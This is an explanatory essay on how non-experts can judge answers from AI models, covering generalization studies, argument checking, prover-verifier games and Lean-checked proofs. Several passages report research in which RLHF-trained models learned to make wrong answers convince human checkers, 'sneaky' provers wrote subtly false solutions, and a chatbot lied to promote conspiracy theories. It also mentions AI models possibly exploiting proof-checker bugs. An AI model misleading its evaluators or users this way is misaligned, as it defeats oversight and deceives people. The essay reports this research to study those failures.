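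Some of the benefit could still carry over. To find out how much, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. In some runs, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In others, the reward came from a "reward model", a second AI model that was trained on human preferences and never saw the correct answer. The table shows four of the results, with the untrained model for comparison. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's reply to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

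| Training | Competition math | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Math problems, marked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Math problems, scored by a reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half math, half chat, scored by a reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat prompts, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on marked math problems improved conversation, but by less than half as much as training on chat prompts did. Using many more marked questions made little difference. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, reached only 30.3%. The pattern was the same for a model with twice as many parameters. Transfer was good in the other direction, and the model trained on chat did almost as well at math as the one trained on math. Yin and colleagues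 suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's preferences.

The models in the second and last rows differ by less than one percentage point in math and programming, but one wins about twice as many comparisons in conversation. Their scores on the marked tests would not help a novice choose between them.

The conversation scores measure which replies a judge prefers, which may differ from what is true or useful. When the researchers replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two models' win rates fell to 8.9% and 21.9%, though their order stayed the same. Hong also found that AI models preferred their own output to better human work, so AI judges can miss the same flaws as the models they judge. The experiment covered only small models that replied once without extended reasoning, and larger models with longer training might show more transfer.

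### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers also need to know whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones, because easy questions take less effort to check. Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer when they divided difficulty more finely. They took six sets of questions, including school science, math and professional knowledge, and collected the answers that more than 4,000 AI models had given to each set. From these they estimated the difficulty of every question with a formula from educational testing:

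probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The researchers sorted each set into ten groups from easiest to hardest, trained each of seven models on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine groups.

Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighboring groups, but its results worsened quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upward. Training on the hardest questions could also harm performance on easy ones. In school science, almost no benefit transferred between difficulty levels, while in grade-school math a moderate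 amount transferred for one family of models and little for another.

The small amount of training may exaggerate how little carries over. Splitting a set of 756 questions into ten groups leaves about 76 in each, and even the largest set provides only about 1,200 per group. Kordi and colleagues also trained the models to imitate correct answers instead of using reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which did use reinforcement learning, sorted problems into five levels and found that models trained on the two hardest levels did better at every level than models trained on the easier three. The two studies had different results on whether training on hard questions helps with easy ones, but neither provides evidence that easy questions are an adequate substitute for hard ones. Both trained models on questions with known answers, but research in which a weaker model supplies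 the answers faces a further difficulty.

The formula also shows why a gradual decline in accuracy may not be reassuring. A model whose ability is two units above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly. The chance falls to 50% if the question is two units harder, and to 12% if it is four units harder. A novice who had checked only the first kind of question would badly overestimate the model's accuracy on the last.

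A novice would also have trouble telling which questions are harder for the model. Kordi and colleagues compared their estimates of difficulty for models with human measures, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and found little or no correlation in most cases. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for the models at 0.49 in a set of grade-school math problems, but at −0.08 in a set of competition problems. So someone who sees a model solve problems that look hard can't assume it will solve the ones that look easy.

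## Can you judge an argument you could not have produced?

A source with a good record on other questions may be less reliable on the one a novice needs answered. But the source can give an argument for its answer, and people can sometimes judge an argument they could never have found themselves.

### When judging is easier than finding

Someone looking for the prime factors of 2,047 could try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed at the ninth prime, 23. Checking a claim that the factors are 23 and 89 takes only one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product is so hard that much of the internet's encryption has relied on that difficulty.

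NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, however hard the proof is to find. For example, the number 23 proves that 2,047 has a factor between 2 and 100. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method can solve the hardest problems in NP.

The definition doesn't guarantee that "no" answers can be checked quickly. A delivery company can add up the distances on a proposed route through 50 towns and confirm that it is shorter than 1,000 km. But there is no known kind of proof that would always let the company quickly check a source's claim that no route is that short. Novices often need experts for this kind of claim, such as the claim that no safer drug would work.

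Many proposals for scalable oversight assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. But the judge still needs some relevant knowledge. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one AI model defends an answer and another challenges it before accepting or rejecting it. The challenger's verdicts were a good guide on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the challenger lacked the necessary knowledge and its verdicts were little better than chance.

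People may also judge arguments more carefully than they produce them. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber propose that the function of human reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments, not to improve the beliefs of a person thinking alone. In ProSocial World (2018), they write that people are "much better at evaluating the reasons of others than their own."

The psychologist Emmanuel Trouche, with Mercier and others, tested this in 2015. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, then evaluated explanations they believed were other people's, one of which was their own. Of those who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% in another. The share who chose the right answer rose from 41% to 62% and from 43% to 64% in the two experiments, Business Insider reports. But about half of the participants did notice, and the researchers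 excluded them. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* mentions that these people tended to have done well on the problems, so some of the others may not have been paying much attention the first time. The problems also required no specialist knowledge, so participants had what they needed to recognize a bad argument once they looked carefully.

### Judging the argument or the person arguing

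Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a hearer in believing its conclusion. In direct justification, the hearer has good reason to think that the premises are true and strongly support the conclusion. Someone who multiplies 23 by 89 has this kind of justification for believing the result. Novices listening to an expert usually don't have it. In indirect justification, the hearer infers from the way a person argues that the person has expertise, and then that the conclusion is probably right.

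If only specialists can check an argument's premises, a layperson usually cannot justify believing its conclusion by evaluating the argument directly. Jorie Kraus's parents, for example, could not check the claims about her missing genes that an argument for clonazepam would rely on, or judge how strongly those claims supported giving her the drug.

Indirect justification requires less knowledge, but it is easy to get wrong. Goldman's main example is an expert who can answer an opponent's objections, so this test requires a second expert. He also considers how quickly and smoothly someone responds, since this may mean the person already knows the evidence and has thought about the counterarguments. But he calls such signs "far more tenuous", because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, adds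 that demeanor is an especially bad guide where people pay for it, as in courts where each side hires its own expert witnesses.

Fluency is an even worse guide to a chatbot's accuracy. A person who talks fluently about kidney disease has probably at least studied it, but a chatbot writes fluently about nearly everything, whether or not it is right. Its fluency therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one and should hardly change a novice's opinion.

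### Why long arguments defeat the judge

Even a novice who understood every step would have trouble judging a long argument. If each of 200 steps is independently sound with probability 0.99, the probability that the whole argument is sound is 0.99^200, or about 13%. For that probability to reach 90%, each step would have to be sound with probability of about 0.9995, or about one flaw in 1,900 steps.

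The judge's mistakes accumulate as well. A judge who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps would object to at least one step in 87% of flawless 200-step arguments. These figures are too pessimistic when errors cluster, and a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. But the figures show why it isn't enough for each step to look convincing.

Checking only some of an argument's steps isn't enough to judge it. A random sample of 20 steps gives a fair idea of how often a source makes mistakes, but if just one of an argument's 200 steps contains a fatal flaw, the sample has only a 10% chance of including that step. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but few other arguments can be written that way.

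For some tasks, however, a small check can test the whole answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give the example of multiplying two matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A judge can multiply both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, without redoing the full multiplication. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five such tests at most once in 32 tries. In their calculation, five small checks met the chosen limits on error, but redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not, because a tired or overloaded person makes too many mistakes. They assumed how demanding each check would be and did not test any people.

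The method works because each random list combines numbers from all over the matrix, so a mistake anywhere is likely to affect the result. Most arguments in medicine or history don't have that structure, so a judge can examine some of the premises without learning anything about the others.

### Giving each judge a single step

One can also divide a long argument among many judges, so that nobody has to follow all of it. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought (2020) tried this "factored evaluation" with Roger Ebert's movie reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, for example, that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine these steps.

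Each judge saw just one step, without the rest of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the evidence. The method accepted an argument only if every step passed. The researchers analyzed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance.

With the most favorable rule for combining the judgments, the method accepted 11 of the 49 arguments, and 10 of those were for true claims. But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The researchers chose that rule after seeing the results, and under other reasonable rules, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps in support of false claims.

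Judges often failed to notice when the evidence left something out. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. In another case, quotations that called activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the claim that they were in high school. Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, but no short quotation did. Dividing an argument reduces the work for each judge but can remove the context that would reveal a mistake.

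### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Researchers have tested whether AI-generated explanations help people recognize wrong answers. In an early experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims were true (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023). Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some workers saw only the claims, while others also saw Wikipedia passages or ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false.

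Workers were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanations. They took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half minutes with the passages. But when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, workers who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, whereas workers without help were right on 49% of the same claims. Some said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

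We can use these figures to estimate how much more likely an explanation is to be right if it convinces someone. Workers agreed with ChatGPT about 87% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. ChatGPT was right on 78% of all the claims and on about 83% of those where its explanation convinced a worker, a difference of just five percentage points. Workers who accepted every verdict would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than those who tried to judge the explanations.

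Training can make this problem worse. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people approve of, usually as predicted by a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the people who check the answers. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions about a long passage and defended its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer. In the second, the model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could test it on their own inputs.

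Approval rose after training, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Imitation of people's judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Imitation of people's general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
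| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used all three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. But the model's wrong arguments had improved. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which readers noticed. Afterward its arguments were consistent, and it made up more plausible statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, and some of the programs passed every test a student wrote. Models rewarded for correct answers instead of approval misled people much less often.

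The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. Still, inconsistency was a useful warning sign that an argument was wrong, until training made wrong arguments consistent.

In recent experiments, people found misleading arguments from larger models at least as good as accurate ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. A fact-checking AI model rated about 91% of the theories false.

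In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative, and rated the two chatbots about equally unbiased. The truth had some advantage, since the chatbot moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also lowered belief to below its starting level.

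The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for a conspiracy theory as when arguing against one. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false statements in its case for a conspiracy fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against a theory hardly changed. So an instruction that participants never saw made a large difference to what they believed, although they could not reliably recognize the misleading arguments themselves. The remaining 4.6-point effect suggests that accuracy isn't enough, because a chatbot can choose true facts that support a false conclusion.

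### Visible reasoning

Many AI models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that these steps invite people to defer to the model, even though they seem to offer what someone needs to judge the answer. Sentences such as "I assumed X, but on reflection I revise that" sound like a person deliberating, so users may conclude that the model understands the problem. The steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and many products show only a summary of them. Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. Their argument is conceptual, and they accept that a visible chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference.

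Lack and colleagues' advice goes too far when a user can check the reasons. A chatbot that gives 23 and 89 as the factors of 2,047 may have recalled them or guessed, but the user can multiply them either way. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the user can test the evidence for a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. Lack and colleagues' advice is stronger when a user can't check the reasons, as with most of those given for a medical diagnosis. A long list of such reasons may make the diagnosis more persuasive without giving the patient any way to test it.

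The reasoning of more accurate models is not necessarily easier to follow either. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models on math, science and logic problems. It gave two weak models increasingly long portions of each chain and recorded how often they then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped the weak models. Across all 12, more accurate models tended to give less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

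Helping a weak model finish a problem is different from helping it find a mistake, but Roytburg and colleagues found that their measure still predicted, to some extent, how well weak models could verify reasoning in math and logic. It was less informative when the reasoning depended on facts. A judge can check a calculation by following every step, but can't tell whether a sentence about a protein is true just by understanding it.

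### Training models to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to write arguments that a weaker judge can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, shows why this might be necessary. They trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with the model's earlier solutions.

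Their remedy was a game between a strong model, the "prover", and a much smaller "verifier". The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on these solutions and repeated the process, so that a trick that worked in one round would be less likely to work in the next.

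The false solutions became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early false solution correctly made Shawna 9 but multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one multiplied correctly but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, so Shawna was 15 and her father was 75 instead of 45. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss this mistake.

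The helpful solutions became easier to judge during training. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as they had judged the model's solutions before any of this training, even though no person had taken part in the game. The model also got better at math, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss the "legibility tax". The method also depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

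Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" learns only to get the right answer. A "translator" then rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On grade-school math problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model they trained with a method like Kirchner's reached only 22.3%. They suggest this model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

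Kim and Lee did not ask people to judge the translations, so it is unclear whether people find them easier to check. About 43% of the translated solutions were still wrong, and clear writing helps with those only if the judge notices the error. Both methods also require training problems with known answers, so their value for questions nobody can yet answer depends on whether training on easy problems also leads to clear writing on hard ones.

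## What does a machine-checked proof settle?

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, however long the proof is and whether or not anyone understands it. The proof must be written in a formal language, which is precise enough to leave nothing to interpretation. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users maintain Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has checked and that new proofs can build on.

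### How a proof assistant works

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first states it in Lean's language: for all natural numbers m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even. Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some k. The author then writes a proof using only permitted steps:

1. Since m is even, m = a + a for some number a.
2. Since n is even, n = b + b for some number b.
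3. So m + n = (a + a) + (b + b).
4. By the rules for rearranging sums, which the library already contains, this equals (a + b) + (a + b).
5. So m + n has the form k + k, with k = a + b, and is therefore even.

Lean turns these steps into one long expression and passes it to the kernel, a small program that applies the basic rules of the logic. The kernel checks that each step follows from a rule, an axiom or an earlier theorem, and that the whole expression proves the stated theorem. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails.

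The kernel also rejects gaps that people would ignore. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. One well-known argument needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1, which is false for some small values of n. Nobody mentions these cases on paper, but in Lean they must be handled separately.

The kernel checks a proof without using any information about its author. A proof by a liar or an AI model gets the same check as one by a famous mathematician. A reader can therefore judge whether the theorem is true without knowing the author's track record, fluency or motives, which Goldman's novices need to know about.

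### What the reader still has to judge

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) considers this a bigger problem than bugs in Lean.

For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A correct formal version is "for every number N, there is a prime p such that p > N **and** p + 2 is prime." Suppose the author instead writes "for every number N, there is a prime p such that **if** p > N, then p + 2 is prime." This looks similar but is trivial to prove. The prime 3 works for every N, because 3 + 2 is prime. Lean would accept this proof, even though it shows nothing about large primes.

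Definitions can mislead as well. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers. As a result, 3 − 5 + 5 = 5 is a theorem.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a novice who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" would probably assume that Lean had checked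 the conjecture.

It matters less if the formal proof differs from the written one. If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if the paper's proof is different or contains mistakes. Gasarch mentions three researchers who argue that the two proofs do differ.

A proof can also assume too much. Lean lets authors add their own axioms, so someone could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean's placeholder "sorry" can stand in for missing steps. Readers can detect both by having Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on.

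Finally, the kernel itself could be faulty. Buzzard mentions a "soundness bug" in Lean, a fault that can let a false proof through, and the worry that AI models might exploit other such bugs. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If true, it gives the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证*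 (2026), Alpöge had a written version of more than 250,000 pages but held it back because it was too hard to read.

No referee could have read that proof in the usual way. Yet one day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it. Volunteers had checked four things:

- **The statement.** The hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted its wording.
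- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The proof.** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The number theorist Andrew Sutherland also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists a run of about 28 minutes for one independent checker. According to Huxiu, Claude wrote another of the checkers, con-leche. Relying on con-leche alone would be a concern, but checkers written by other people gave the same result, and con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

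Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is only a few lines long, so the experts had to judge those lines and the definitions behind them instead of 17 million lines. Novices who can't read the statement still depend on experts, but for a much smaller question, which many people without a stake in Anthropic can answer.

### A counterexample anyone can check, and one nobody can write out

Some results need no proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how much such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same everywhere and not zero, another map of the same kind can reverse the first, so two different inputs can never give the same output. In July 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample found with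 Anthropic's Claude Fable. It fits into a single social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Anyone can use school arithmetic to check that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Showing that the determinant is always −2 takes a longer but routine calculation. Finding the map is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero, while a general polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the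 Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map in a second proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, but readers don't need this check.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns how many edges you must follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, three are always enough. The conjecture held that the number needed never grows faster than some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In November 2026, an OpenAI model disproved it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the result because it has a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. An AI model told Huiberts that the smallest counterexample in the paper has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Nobody could write out the coordinates of even one of its corners, so people can check the reasoning about the shape but can't inspect it directly.

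In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI released Lean-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two similar calculations, the determinant and the permanent. For a square table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant stays fairly easy to compute for larger tables, but the AI models proved that the number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof when it appeared. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), considers the Lean certificate much stronger than what journals normally require.

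The certainty of a machine-checked proof covers only the exact theorem. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. After the proof of VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP rose only from 95% to 96%, and Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result gives no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computers. A novice might still take the proof as nearly settling P ≠ NP.

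### What mathematicians did after the check

In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that his adviser asked him to read a difficult new proof in 1985. He spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". Readers of a Lean certificate are in much the same position. They know that the theorem is true but may have no idea why, or what else the method could prove.

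Mathematicians therefore kept working on results that Lean had already checked. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even good approximate solutions are hard to find. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues and an AI model, then gave talks to explain it. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, Aaronson (2026) hopes that people who understand the ideas in these papers will find new uses for them. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that experts on the Hirsch conjecture are planning an online seminar.

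Tao's post shows what such work can add. The formula for the Jacobian counterexample looks like a miracle, and checking the arithmetic doesn't explain why it works. Tao derives it from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which usually has three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output.

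Sometimes mathematicians understand an approach before Lean has checked it. In December, OpenAI released two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that certain four-dimensional shapes are really spheres. Only one came with a Lean proof. Morrison had helped to develop the mathematics behind the other, but jokes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that the disproof may be "nonsense" until Lean has checked it, and has started to formalize it.

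### Does a proof have to be readable?

Philosophers argued about this long before Lean existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. They used a computer to check more cases than a person could. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko claimed that accepting their proof changed what mathematical knowledge is. Proofs had always been surveyable, he said, meaning a mathematician could go through them from beginning to end. He argued that belief in the four-color theorem resembled belief based on an experiment, because it rested partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly.

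Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Others can follow Simon's early proofs, but later "Simon says" is enough for the Martians to accept a theorem. Tymoczko thought trusting the computer was similar, although there were good reasons to consider it reliable.

Paul Teller replied that surveying is a way to find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. A computer gives mathematicians another way. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs also contain long calculations, which readers accept because they believe someone did them correctly. Fortnow's experience supports their point, since he gave up on fully understanding several major theorems and trusted the authors and other readers instead.

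Teller seems right about what a proof is, and Tymoczko seems right about the evidence for believing that one exists. Confidence in the Riemann proof does depend on facts about software and hardware, but the comparison with Simon doesn't fit Lean well. The Martians have to trust Simon, while anyone with a large enough computer can run the checkers on Alpöge's proof. A fault in one checker is also unlikely to be in all of them.

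### Claims that Lean can't check

Formalizing a proof used to take years, but AI has made it much faster. In September 2026, an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project Buzzard was still working on, as he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The larger obstacle to using machine-checked proofs elsewhere is that few claims outside mathematics have a formal statement that captures what people want to know.

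This is a problem even for questions close to mathematics. Researchers cared about the Hirsch conjecture because of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems. In its textbook form, the method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a shape. The disproof means that this version can't always be fast. But Huiberts explains that real programs slightly alter the numbers in the problem and use other tricks, so the theorem has little practical relevance. Someone who concluded from it that planning software is slow would be wrong, although the theorem is certain.

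In medicine, a machine-checked proof settles much less. Someone could write axioms about genes, proteins and clonazepam, and Lean could check a proof from them that the drug will help a child like Jorie Kraus. Experiments with cells and patients would still be needed to learn whether the axioms are true. Explanations of why an empire fell and forecasts of what a new tax will do also depend on evidence. People disagree even about what moral words such as "fair" mean, so they would not agree on which statement to prove.

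Lean can still check parts of such questions. Programmers use it to verify software, and a hospital could use it to prove that a program always calculates drug doses according to a given formula. The hospital would still need evidence from patients to find out whether the formula gives safe doses.

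## What can questioning the source reveal?

Few claims outside mathematics come with a proof that a program can check, but a novice can usually question the source. Some questions draw out further claims that the novice can check. Jorie Kraus's parents, for example, could ask what clonazepam should do to her skin cells, and the laboratory could then check the answer. Other questions commit the source to statements that may contradict each other. An adviser might say on Monday that an investment can't lose money, and on Friday that it pays well because it is risky. A novice can also demand details chosen at random. An auditor who asks for the receipts for 20 randomly chosen payments learns something about the whole ledger, because the company could not know which receipts to prepare.

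### Socrates and the courtroom

In the *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only a doctor can examine a doctor, but he also questions the young Charmides about temperance without claiming to be an expert on it. Charmides defines temperance as a kind of quietness. Socrates gets him to agree that temperance is always admirable, and then that it is more admirable to read, write and wrestle quickly than quietly. Charmides can't consistently hold all three claims, so he gives up his definition.

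Socrates didn't need a theory of temperance to find the contradiction, but he had to understand each statement well enough to notice it. A novice questioning a chemist often can't do that, because two statements about a reaction may contradict each other in a way that only someone who knows chemistry would notice. A contradiction also doesn't show which statement is false.

Cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness, adds pressure to change the story. Experiments with eyewitnesses suggest that it can make testimony less accurate, although the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed people a film of a crime and took their statements. About four weeks later, a trainee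 barrister cross-examined them, knowing that changes on four particular points would help the client. Of the witnesses, 73% changed at least one of the four answers. They changed correct answers as well as wrong ones, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%.

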